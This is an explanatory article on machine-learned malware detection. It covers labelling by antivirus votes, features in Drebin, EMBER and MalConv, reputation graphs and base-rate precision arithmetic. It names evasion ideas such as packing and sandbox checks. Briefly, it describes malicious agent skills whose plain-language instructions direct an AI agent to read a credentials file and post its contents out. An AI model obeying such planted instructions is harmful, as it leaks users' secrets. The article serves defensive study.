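# Machine-Learned Detection of Malicious Code: Base Rates, Distribution Shift and Adversaries

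## What a malicious-code detector has to decide

Malicious code is code written or altered to harm the person or system that runs it. It may be a Windows program, a phone app, a script, a package that developers build into their own software, or an agent skill, which is a bundle of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to gain an ability. A malicious-code detector examines an item of any of these kinds and returns a verdict, which other software usually uses to block the item, hold it for a human analyst or let it through. The oldest detectors apply criteria that people wrote by hand. Many newer ones learn their criteria from large collections of examples labelled malicious or benign, and return a score that represents how likely the item is to be malicious.

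### The same behaviour in a password manager and in a thief

Web browsers store saved passwords in files on the user's computer. A program that copies passwords from those files may or may not be malicious, depending on why it copies them.

New customers of the password manager Bitwarden usually want to bring their old passwords with them, so its desktop app can copy passwords directly from the browser's files into the customer's encrypted vault. The customer starts the import from a menu, picks the browser and may have to type the computer's password to authorise it. LummaC2, an "information stealer" that went on sale on Russian-language criminal forums in 2022, targets the same data. *Threat Actors Deploy LummaC2 Malware to Exfiltrate Sensitive Data from Organizations* (2025), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the commands that the malware takes from its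 operators' server. One of them, which the agencies label "Steal Browser Data", needs only a path to read from and a name for the output. The malware sends the stolen data to the operators, and according to Cloudflare's *Loot, load, and repeat*, a bundle of credentials from one machine sells for $1 to $100 or more.

The two programs perform many of the same file operations, and some security products confuse them. Bitwarden's help page *Import from Chrome, Edge, & Chromium Browsers* warns customers that some endpoint-security software (which monitors users' own machines) flags the helper program that does the reading, and explains how administrators can let it run.

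The code in this pair differs. An analyst who traced the passwords would find that one program stores them in an encrypted vault and the other sends them to a criminal's server. Sometimes the legitimate and malicious uses involve the same code. ADF Solutions' *My anti-virus alerted me about "LaZagne password recovery"* tells customers that some antivirus programs will flag LaZagne, an open-source tool for recovering stored passwords that the company's forensic product uses. An intruder could run the same file, and no inspection of its bytes would reveal whether an intruder or an investigator was using it.

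Antivirus companies have long had an intermediate label, "riskware", for tools of this sort, but it has not worked very well. NirSoft, a small developer of Windows utilities including password-recovery tools, complained in *antivirus companies cause big headache* (2009) that users took "Riskware" for the name of a virus that had infected its programs. Six years later, NirSoft scored the 57 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many engines at once, on how they treated its utilities. BetaNews' *NirSoft rates antivirus engines for false positives* (2015) reported that NirSoft gave extra points to engines whose alerts explained the detection accurately, with words such as "passwordrevealer" or "not-a-virus". Even with a better label, the security product still has to either let the file run or block it.

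David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, calls the choice of which behaviours count as malicious "highly subjective" in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. His example is a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker doing what the machine's owner wants, or something the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else. This subjectivity also makes verdicts hard to check. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, which describes an AI system for reverse-engineering software, notes that malware classification has no "computable validator", so only expert review can settle whether a verdict was right. A learned detector gets its criteria from labels that are also subjective and hard to check.

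### Why no detector can be perfect

Even if a detector ignores purpose and checks only for an exactly defined behaviour, no program can always give the right answer. Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses in 1983, showed this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. The definition does not require the program to do harm. He describes a harmless virus that asks permission and compresses the programs it infects to save disk space, and he notes that a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) meets the definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether a program is a virus is therefore a much better defined question than whether it is malicious.

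Now assume that someone has built a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes, and it returns "true" if the program is a virus and "false" if it is not. Cohen writes a program, CV for "contradictory virus", which contains a copy of D and works as follows:

1. Run D on CV itself.
2. If D returns "false", infect another program.
3. If D returns "true", infect nothing.

Suppose a program CV runs the detector D on itself and infects another program only if D returns "false". If D returns "true", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D was wrong. If D returns "false", CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D was wrong again. D must return one or the other, so a perfect D cannot exist. The same construction works against any detector, because whoever writes CV needs only a copy of that detector.

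The reasoning closely follows Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Evans gives a second proof that makes the link explicit. Take any program P and build a new one that first runs P and then infects a file. The new program reaches the infection only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector could also determine whether P stops, which Turing showed no program can do for every P. The argument would fail if P itself infected files and then ran forever, so Evans redirects everything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system.

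This version of the proof hardly depends on viruses. It would still work if "infect a file" were replaced with "send the saved passwords to a stranger". More generally, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) presents this theorem alongside Cohen's result. Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Recent theory still starts from these results. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical study of viruses that rewrite themselves, restates that no algorithm can always detect a virus or recognise its descendants.

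Any detector that always returns a verdict is therefore wrong about some programs. The proof does not show how many such programs there are or whether anyone will ever encounter them. Evans notes that it constructs one program that the detector gets wrong, so the detector could still be right nearly all the time. He adds that the proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory. Real machines have finite memory, so in principle one could simulate a program until it stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is impractical because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states.

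The undecidability theorem also allows a detector to avoid one kind of error entirely, since it can catch every virus by flagging every program or avoid false alarms by flagging none. The proof does not determine whether a usable detector errs on one in ten or one in a million of the programs people actually write and run, so that rate has to be measured.

### Signatures, rules and learned classifiers

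Cohen then showed a simple detector and how to beat it. His sample virus marks each file it infects by putting "1234567" on the first line. A modified run command can look for that line and block any program that has it. If the attacker changes the mark to "123456", the check misses the virus.

A signature is a pattern taken from a known malicious item, such as the string "1234567", that a scanner looks for in other items. A blocklist identifies whole files, usually by storing a short digest of each one. Both methods need little computation and seldom raise a false alarm, since an innocent program is unlikely to match by chance. However, they work only if someone has already seen the item or a close variant of it.

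Hand-written rules, which the antivirus trade calls heuristics, describe a type of behavior rather than a particular piece of code. An analyst might write a rule that flags any program, other than a browser, that opens the browser's password file. The rule would catch a newly written password stealer, but it would also flag the Bitwarden importer. MajorGeeks, a software download site, says password extraction is one reason heuristics so often flag NirSoft's tools. The analyst can add exceptions, but each one takes work, and an attacker may find a way to make malware qualify for it.

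A learned classifier gets its rule from labelled examples. Engineers collect many malicious and benign items, describe each by measurable features, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. Opening the password file might then raise the score somewhat, and a publisher with a long record might lower it. A connection to an unknown server might raise it a great deal if the program also opens the password file, but hardly at all otherwise. The training procedure can weigh thousands of such combinations, far more than a person could write down, which is how a classifier can recognise a malicious program that matches no existing signature. However, the classifier depends on its examples. If the labellers treated password-recovery tools as malware, the classifier will too, and if the malicious examples shared some irrelevant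 trait, the model may come to rely on it.

Vendors use these methods in sequence. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, describe the usual order on a Windows machine. Blocklists and signatures come first. Files they leave unresolved go to a learned classifier that examines each file without running it (static analysis). A second classifier handles only the files that are still unresolved, watching their behaviour when the user opens them (dynamic analysis). By then a malicious program has already started, so the product can only quarantine it, delete files or raise an alert.

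### Where detectors work

Users' own machines, or endpoints, are the oldest setting. Microsoft's Defender alone scans more than a billion devices a month, according to NAND Research. Detectors there must decide quickly. Security companies can run a suspect file in a sandbox, an isolated machine kept for the purpose, but Kaya and colleagues point out that this takes too long for someone waiting to open an attachment.

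An app store can take more time because its operator can examine an app before offering it to the public. The operator can also restrict what apps may do, which changes the code its detectors have to classify.

Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, are public stores of reusable code. Publishers release new versions continually, and automated systems may download a new version within minutes. Even a trusted name is weak evidence that a release is safe. On 22 April 2026, a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line package was available through npm under the product's usual name from 5:57 to 7:30 in the evening, US Eastern time. Bitwarden (2026) found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' vaults. A detector that gave weight to the publisher's good record would have counted it in the package's favour, and a detector that needed two hours would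 have finished after the package was no longer available.

Hubs for agent skills are the newest of these settings. A skill may be mostly plain-language instructions to the agent, so the harmful part can be an instruction to read a credentials file and post its contents to some address. A scanner that examines only the accompanying scripts would miss it.

### Counting the errors

Since no detector could be perfect, Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number, and setting a threshold at which the system reports. The standard measures of a detector describe this trade-off. Suppose that 200 items reach a detector and 20 of them are malicious.

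| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Benign | 9 (false positives) | 171 (true negatives) | 180 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Suppose a detector scans 200 items, 20 of them malicious, and flags 18 of the malicious items and 9 of the benign ones. The **base rate** is the share of all items that are malicious (20 of 200, or 10%). The **true-positive rate**, or recall, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of benign items that it flags (9 of 180, or 5%). **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are malicious (18 of 27, or about 67%).

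People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. In this example the false-positive rate is 5%, but a third of the alarms are false. The false-positive rate depends only on benign items, while precision depends on both rows of the table, so precision falls as malicious items become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

A detector that produces scores also needs a **threshold**, the score above which it flags an item. Raising the threshold in the example might leave 14 malicious items flagged and only 2 benign ones. The true-positive rate drops to 70%, the false-positive rate drops to about 1%, and precision rises to 87.5%. Lowering it might catch all 20 malicious items but raise 45 false alarms, which reduces precision to 31%. The model is the same in all three cases. Evans describes this as a dilemma for vendors, because too many false alarms annoy customers and too few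 alarms let real viruses through. A true-positive rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Kaya and colleagues report the two together, as the share of malware caught at a threshold that flags 1% of benign items.

The **AUC**, or area under the curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. An AUC of 1 means that every malicious item scores above every benign one, and random scores give about 0.5. Ties aside, the AUC is also the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one. The example contains 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the malicious item scores higher in 3,420 of them. The AUC measures only ranking, so two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold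 a company uses.

All of these figures describe a detector's performance on one particular set of items. **Distribution shift** is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. It can occur because code has changed over time or because the test items came from a different source, and the error rates from the test may then no longer hold.

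## How code is turned into a score

A learned classifier works on numbers, so engineers must describe each program as numbers before training one. The features and labels they choose limit every later step, because a model cannot use a property that the features leave out or learn a distinction that the labels do not make.

### Labels from antivirus votes

Security companies can gather files from their customers' machines, but outside researchers depend on shared collections, above all VirusTotal. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used VirusTotal to build the dataset of 3.2 million files described in *EMBER2024*. Every day for 64 weeks, they listed the files submitted to VirusTotal for the first time. From each week's files they drew a fixed number of each file type, half malicious and half benign, and left out near-duplicates. They could publish descriptions and labels but not the files.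 Anderson and Roth (2018) explain in *EMBER*, the forerunner of that dataset, that copyright often prevents researchers from sharing benign programs.

Labelling programs is harder than collecting them. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that an analyst may need more than ten hours to characterise one program. At that rate, labelling EMBER2024 by hand would have taken 32 million hours. Researchers therefore usually label a file by how many of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus engines flag it.

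There is no agreed number, and four well-known datasets use four different rules. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) and *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describe two of these datasets, both of Android apps.

| Dataset | Votes for "benign" | Votes for "malicious" | Files in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0 or 1 of 10 chosen engines | 2 or more of the 10 | None, but the researchers removed adware |
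| EMBER | 0 | More than 40 | Neither label |
| LAMDA | 0 | 4 or more | Discarded |
| EMBER2024 | 0, after a later re-scan | 5 or more unrelated engines | Discarded |

Under these rules, an app that three of Drebin's ten engines flagged, and no others, would be malware in Drebin and absent from LAMDA.

If one vote were enough to label a file as malware, every engine's false alarms would become malware labels. Requiring a unanimous vote would find almost no malware, because some engines detect far less than others. On the malware in the Drebin collection, the ten engines' individual detection rates ranged from 4% to 96%. A high threshold gives more reliable labels, but it keeps only malware that most of the industry already recognises, and Anderson and Roth acknowledge that their 40-vote rule makes EMBER a relatively "easy" dataset. Votes are also not independent, because some vendors license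 another vendor's engine or share data with it, so Joyce and colleagues counted only engines with no known relationship. Even then, a classifier trained on votes learns to imitate the engines, including any mistakes they have in common.

Verdicts also change, because vendors may take weeks to update their engines to catch new malware. Joyce and colleagues retrieved each file's results within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later, and they made sure that every apparently benign file had a re-scan after at least 30 days. They found 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that enough engines later flagged for them to count as malicious. Their own classifiers also struggled with these files. In training data labeled with the first-day verdicts, the files would have counted as benign.

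Waiting corrects many of these labels, but it makes the training data older. With a 30-day wait, the newest benign examples are a month old when training starts. Waiting also doesn't correct the labels of malware that the engines never detect.

Voting works worst for software that is unwanted but not clearly malicious. Arp and colleagues removed adware from their collection because they placed it in a "twilight zone" between malware and benign software. Engines disagree about password-recovery tools and similar programs, so the rules that discard files with a few votes probably remove many of these too. A deployed detector still has to score such programs after training on few examples of them.

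### App permissions and calls in a weighted sum

The Drebin collection is named after a detector whose model is about the simplest in wide use. The detector was designed to run on a phone. It takes its features from an Android app's manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the app needs, and from the app's code, which it disassembles but does not run.

Drebin extracts eight sets of text strings from an Android app's manifest and code. The manifest lists the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components and the system events it waits for, such as the phone finishing a restart. The code provides network addresses, calls that need a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, and calls that often occur in malware. Each distinct string is one feature, with a value of 1 if the app contains it and 0 otherwise. Drebin's dataset of about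 129,000 apps produced roughly 545,000 features, nearly all of them 0 for any given app.

A linear model gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a feature's value, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive weight pushes the score towards "malicious" and a negative weight pushes it towards "benign". Drebin sets its weights with a support vector machine, a training method that looks for the flat boundary that separates the malicious and benign examples by the widest margin. It then compares the sum directly with a threshold. Many other classifiers first pass the sum through the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

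p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive sums approach 1 and large negative sums approach 0.

Arp and colleagues published the features that contributed most to detecting FakeInstaller, a family of apps that secretly send text messages to expensive numbers:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Call to sendSMS | 1.12 |
| Permission to send text messages | 0.84 |
| Telephone hardware | 0.57 |
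| Call to sendTextMessage | 0.52 |
| Permission to read the phone's state | 0.50 |

Suppose an app has these five features and no others with any weight, and b is −3 (a value invented for this example). The weights add up to 3.55, so z is 0.55 and p is about 0.63. Now suppose a legitimate messaging app has the same five features, plus others that are common in benign apps, with weights totalling −1.5. Its z is −0.95 and its p is about 0.28. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first app and pass the second. Without the sendSMS call, the first app's score would fall to 0.36 and it would pass too.

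A score of 0.63 does not necessarily mean that 63% of apps with that score are malicious. Whether it does depends on how the model was fitted and on the mix of malicious and benign apps in the training data.

In the researchers' tests, Drebin detected 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Most of the benign apps it wrongly flagged used text messages and sensitive data, like the messaging app in the example, but had few benign features to lower the score. Because the score is a sum, Drebin can also list the features that contributed most and describe them to the user in sentences, such as one stating that the app uses the camera.

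Because the score is a sum, each feature adds the same amount whatever else the app contains. The model therefore cannot treat a network connection as suspicious only in apps that also read passwords, unless an engineer adds that combination as a separate feature. The features also record that a call is present but not what the app does with the result. An app that reads the phone's identifier and contacts a server gets the same features whether or not it sends the identifier to that server.

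Some code is missing from the features. An app can encrypt part of its code, download more after installation, or use reflection to choose which function to call while running. Drebin can detect a call that loads hidden code, but it cannot examine the code being loaded. It did badly on Gappusin, a malware family whose apps mainly download other malicious apps and so contain little that looks harmful.

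Drebin also performed poorly on malware families absent from its training data, although adding just ten samples of a family raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent. A feature that never occurred in training has no weight, and engineers often remove rare features too, to keep the model small. Haque and colleagues extracted Drebin's features from a million apps dating from 2013 to 2025. They started with 9.69 million distinct strings and kept 4,561. Their cut-off drops any string found in fewer than about one app in a thousand, so it would remove a server address used by a single small malware family.

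### File headers and imports in decision trees

Windows programs have a highly structured format, though they have no manifest of permissions. A program in the Portable Executable (PE) format begins with headers that describe the rest of the file, followed by sections that hold code, data and resources such as icons. Its import table lists functions the program needs from Windows or other libraries.

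Anderson and Roth turned this structure into a feature format that many researchers have since adopted. Five of its eight groups of features come from parsing the file: general facts such as its size, the header fields, the imported functions, the exported functions that other programs can call, and the properties of each section. The other three can be computed for any file. One counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. Another measures entropy, or how random the bytes look, in overlapping windows of 2,048 bytes, because compressed and encrypted data look nearly random. The last summarises readable text, including the number of web addresses and Windows registry keys.

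Programs import different numbers of functions, but most models need a list of fixed length, so EMBER uses a "hashing trick". A formula assigns each function name, such as "kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA", to one of 1,024 slots, and the program's functions fill in the slots. This removes the need to maintain a master list of functions, but unrelated functions may share a slot, and the model cannot then tell them apart. The original format describes each program with 2,351 numbers. The version that Joyce and colleagues released uses 2,568, and adds details of the file's digital signature, 76 text patterns and 88 kinds of warning that software gives when parsing a damaged or unusual file. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still used EMBER files scanned before 2018 for its experiments.

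The usual model for these features is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, which Anderson and Roth trained with a program called LightGBM. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might first check whether any section has very high entropy and, only if so, whether the file has a signature. Each path ends in a number. Training builds one tree, measures the remaining errors, builds a second tree to reduce them, and so on. To score a new file, the model adds up the numbers from all the trees and applies the logistic function to the sum. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, a missing signature can matter a lot in a high-entropy file and very little elsewhere, a difference that a plain weighted sum of the features can't capture.

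Anderson and Roth's model had 100 decision trees with 31 leaves each and trained in three hours. It detected about 93% of malicious test files with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

These features describe a program's packaging better than its behavior. The import table shows that a program can open files and connect to the internet, but it does not show which files, in what order or under what conditions. The original format counts web addresses without recording them, so an update server and a criminal's server look the same.

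Packing hides even more of a program, because a packer compresses or encrypts most of it and adds a small routine that restores it at run time. The visible imports and text may then mostly belong to that routine. High entropy can reveal that a file is packed, but Raff and colleagues point out that many benign programs are packed too.

### Raw bytes in a neural network

Both of these methods need experts to choose the features. Raff and colleagues wanted to do without that step, partly because malware often breaks the rules of the file format and is hard to parse. Their network, MalConv, takes the bytes of the file as they are and works as follows:

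1. It takes up to 2 megabytes of the file. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), it pads shorter files and cuts off the rest of longer ones.
2. It replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers, which it learns during training. Byte values work more like letters than quantities (65 is not more similar to 66 than to 200), so using the values directly would mislead the network.
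3. It divides the file into windows of 500 bytes, about 4,000 for a full-length input, and applies 128 filters to each. A filter is a set of learned weights that gives a high value when a window contains a certain kind of pattern. Each filter has a gate, a second set of weights that produces a number between 0 and 1 and so controls how much of the value gets through.
4. For each filter, it keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the file. This is called max-pooling, and it reduces the whole file to 128 numbers.
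5. Its final layers convert those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) gives 0.5 as the cut-off for calling the file malware.

Max-pooling suits programs because the parts of a PE file can appear in almost any order without changing what it does. It also helps when an attacker inserts a little malicious code into a large harmless program, because averaging over all the windows would dilute the evidence. Raff and colleagues tried training on short chunks of each file instead. Those models reached up to 95% accuracy but often only 65% to 80% on new data. Most chunks of a malicious file contain ordinary code, and labelling them all malicious forced the models to memorise irrelevant material.

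Increasing MalConv's training set from 400,000 files to 2 million raised its accuracy from 88.1% to 94.0% on a public test set and from 89.6% to 90.9% on a set from an antivirus company. Training on the larger set took a month on eight graphics processors. In 224 programs examined to see which parts of a file influenced the score, around 60% of the influential windows were in the PE header, and the rest included code, data and resources. So the network relied heavily on the part of the file that experts had already singled out, even though it wasn't given expert features.

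It was not clearly better than the experts' features, either. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind EMBER, which took ten days, and it detected 92.2% of malware at a false-positive rate below 0.1%, slightly less than their untuned trees. Researchers have since moved on to transformers, the type of network used in large language models, but *Bytes to Threats* (2026) still describes the length of the input as a major challenge. (Language models can also read code as text and give a verdict directly, which is a different approach.)

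MalConv misses anything after its 2-megabyte limit. It can detect that two patterns both occur in a file, but max-pooling discards their positions, so the network cannot directly represent a link between a function near the beginning and the data it uses near the end. Raff and colleagues expected it to miss most such links. Packing is also a problem, since the bytes of an encrypted program reveal little about what it will do once decrypted.

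### Actions recorded at run time

A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything else, and a monitor can record what it does next. Kaya and colleagues define a trace as the sequence of actions, such as opening files and starting processes, that a program performs in one run. Many models treat a trace like a sentence in which each action is a word. An encoder, usually a neural network, condenses the sequence into a list of numbers, and a classifier turns that list into a score.

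A trace preserves the order of a program's actions, so it may distinguish programs that would have the same entries in a feature list. For instance, it could show whether a program that read the browser's password file then wrote to its own vault or contacted an unfamiliar server.

Engineers still decide which actions to record and in how much detail. Raff and colleagues describe an earlier system that tracked only 60 types of call to the core of Windows. It would not have recorded damage that a program did through other calls.

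A more basic limit is that a trace covers only one run. If malware is waiting for a certain date or a command from its operators, the trace contains nothing harmful. Some malware also checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it is. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware does this, and they found that models trained on sandbox traces can learn a misleading shortcut of treating very short traces as a sign of malware. Even a complete trace would not distinguish malicious from legitimate use of a tool like LaZagne, because only the user's purpose differs.

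### Reputation instead of content

A detector can also use a file's history instead of its contents. Reputation models estimate whether a file is trustworthy from facts such as who published it, whether it has a valid digital signature, how long it has existed and how many machines have it.

An early large example was Polonium, which the security company Symantec deployed in August 2010. Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011) used reports from 48 million machines about 903 million files to build a graph that connected each file to the machines where it had appeared. Each machine had a reputation score based on how people used it, and they assumed that good files tend to appear on many machines and on machines with good reputations.

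Every file starts with an estimated probability of being good. For files that Symantec had already judged, this is 0.99 if good and 0.01 if bad, and for the others it depends on how many machines have the file. The algorithm, a version of belief propagation, then adjusts each estimate using the machines connected to the file. Each machine changes the estimate only slightly. A machine that is certainly good favors the file being good by 0.501 to 0.499, which multiplies the odds by about 1.004. Three such machines raise the odds by 1.2%, and a thousand raise them about 55-fold. The new file estimates then change the machines' reputations, and the process repeats.

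Among files that had appeared on at least four machines, Polonium detected 87% of malware after seven rounds, at a false-positive rate of 1%. For files on two or three machines, the detection rate after one round was 48%, which Chau and colleagues considered too low to be usable. They suggested returning "unknown" for new files and files on fewer than about five machines.

About 850 million of the 903 million files had each appeared on only one machine. Chau and colleagues believed that some were malware that attackers had altered for each victim, and that others were legitimate programs that Windows had modified during installation or first use. A model that relies on prevalence cannot distinguish the two kinds.

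Later systems used more evidence. *Guilt by Association* worked with 10.1 billion files from 119 million machines. *Real-Time Detection of Malware Downloads via Large-Scale URL-File-Machine Graph Mining* added the web addresses that files came from and properties such as whether a file was packed or had a valid signature.

A model can use a publisher's record to help score a new file, but that record is evidence about the publisher, not the code, as the malicious Bitwarden package showed. Conversely, an honest independent developer's first program has no known publisher and no users, so a model may score it much like malware made for one victim.

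### Choosing a threshold and a place in the chain

Whatever the representation, engineers have to choose a threshold above which a score counts as malicious. They usually decide what false-positive rate they can accept, then score a large set of benign files that the model did not see in training. For a rate of 0.1% on 100,000 benign files, they would set the threshold so that no more than 100 files score above it. Anderson and Roth's trees needed a threshold of 0.871 to keep the false-positive rate below 0.1%, and detected about 93% of malicious files at that setting. Allowing a false-positive rate of up to 1% raised the detection rate to 98.2%.

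How many false alarms are acceptable depends on where the detector is used. Arp and colleagues thought a 1% false-positive rate was low enough for a phone because the average US smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, which works out to about 0.4 false alarms per phone. The antivirus engines they compared with Drebin had lower rates, between 0% and 0.3%. Chau and colleagues accepted 1% because Symantec's other tools could override Polonium's mistakes.

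A detector in a chain can leave some files for the next stage to classify. For example, a static classifier with two thresholds might block files that score above 0.95, allow those below 0.05, and pass the rest to a behavioural classifier.

However, the stages cannot be tuned entirely separately. If signatures and static models have already dealt with the obvious files, the behavioural classifier receives mostly difficult ones. A threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate on a general collection may give a very different rate on those files.

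## Why most alarms can be false when malicious code is rare

Someone who receives an alarm needs to know how likely the flagged file is to be malicious. If the base rate is low, most alarms can be false even if the detector is very good.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector scans a million files, 1,000 of them malicious. It flags 99% of the malicious files and 1% of the benign ones.

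| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms are correct, so precision is 9%. The detector misclassifies the same proportion of benign and malicious files, but there are 999 times as many benign files. Its "pass" verdicts are very reliable, since only about one passed file in 99,000 is malicious.

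Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of rates. Write P(M) for the probability that a file is malicious, P(F) for the probability that the detector flags it, and P(M | F) for the probability that a flagged file is malicious, which is the precision. The probability that a file is both malicious and flagged can be worked out in two ways:

P(F) × P(M | F) = P(M) × P(F | M)

Dividing by P(F) gives the theorem:

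P(M | F) = P(M) × P(F | M) / P(F)

Here P(M) is the base rate, b, and P(F | M) is the true-positive rate, TPR. Every flagged file is either malicious or benign, so P(F) is the sum of b × TPR and (1 − b) × FPR, where FPR is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The formula is simpler in odds. The share of flagged files that are benign has the same denominator, with (1 − b) × FPR on top. Dividing one share by the other cancels the denominator and leaves:

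odds after an alarm = (TPR / FPR) × odds before it

In the example, the odds that a file is malicious start at 1 to 999. The detector's likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR, is 99% / 1%, or 99, so an alarm raises the odds to 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. The likelihood ratio measures how strong an alarm is as evidence that a file is malicious.

The ratio also shows that reducing false positives would raise precision more than catching the remaining malicious files. If the detector caught every malicious file instead of 99% of them, precision would rise from 9.0% to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 16.5%. As a rule of thumb, a detector that catches nearly all malicious files needs a false-positive rate about equal to the base rate for half of its alarms to be correct.

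The next table gives the precision of a detector that catches 99% of malicious items.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0% | 49.8% | 90.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 49.8% | 90.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 49.7% |

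Each column describes one detector. A researcher who tested the first detector on equal numbers of malicious and benign files would report 99% precision, but for a customer with one malicious file in 10,000, 99 in 100 alarms would be false.

The AUC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to defences against deepfake fraud and recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests concentrating checks on high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks may make up a larger share of the cases checked.

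### How rare malicious code is

The base rate varies widely between settings. Sophos' *How much malware is out there, anyway?* estimated that malware made up about 0.4% of the files in the security company's customer data in May 2020. In *MalGuard* (2025), a detector scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and flagged 144. Reviewers confirmed that 113 of these were malicious, or 0.18% of the uploads. That is a minimum because it excludes any malicious packages the detector missed.

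*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 agent skills from two community registries, or 0.16%. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in another registry, ClawHub, roughly 20% of its total. A detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of about 61% in the first two registries and 99.6% in ClawHub.

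MalGuard's precision was 78%, which required a false-positive rate of only about 0.05%. Of its 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos that users had uploaded and six were pranks, including one that displayed "Crazy Thursday" messages.

The base rate can also be zero. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports two trials of a detector for malicious Python packages. On PyPI, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the detector produced an average of 2.48 correct alarms and 2.18 false ones a day, a precision of 53%. The researchers also used a more sensitive setting to monitor 584 packages that a large software company used. All 46 alarms in 37 days were false, because no one attacked any of those packages during the trial. The precision of 0% does not measure whether the detector would have caught an attack. The company might reasonably accept about one false alarm a day in order to learn of an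 attack if one occurs.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging what a test result means without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

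He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belonged to an attack. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be correct.

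Axelsson also considered a higher false-positive rate of one in 1,000. He treated each group of ten records as one event, which made 100,000 events a day. The site's single security officer would then get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected that someone whose alarms were false 98% of the time would soon stop checking. There were no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

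He concluded that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, not with the number of harmless events. By that standard, the anomaly detectors he reviewed, which flag anything unusual, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to his target in tests, but he doubted that those results would hold in real use.

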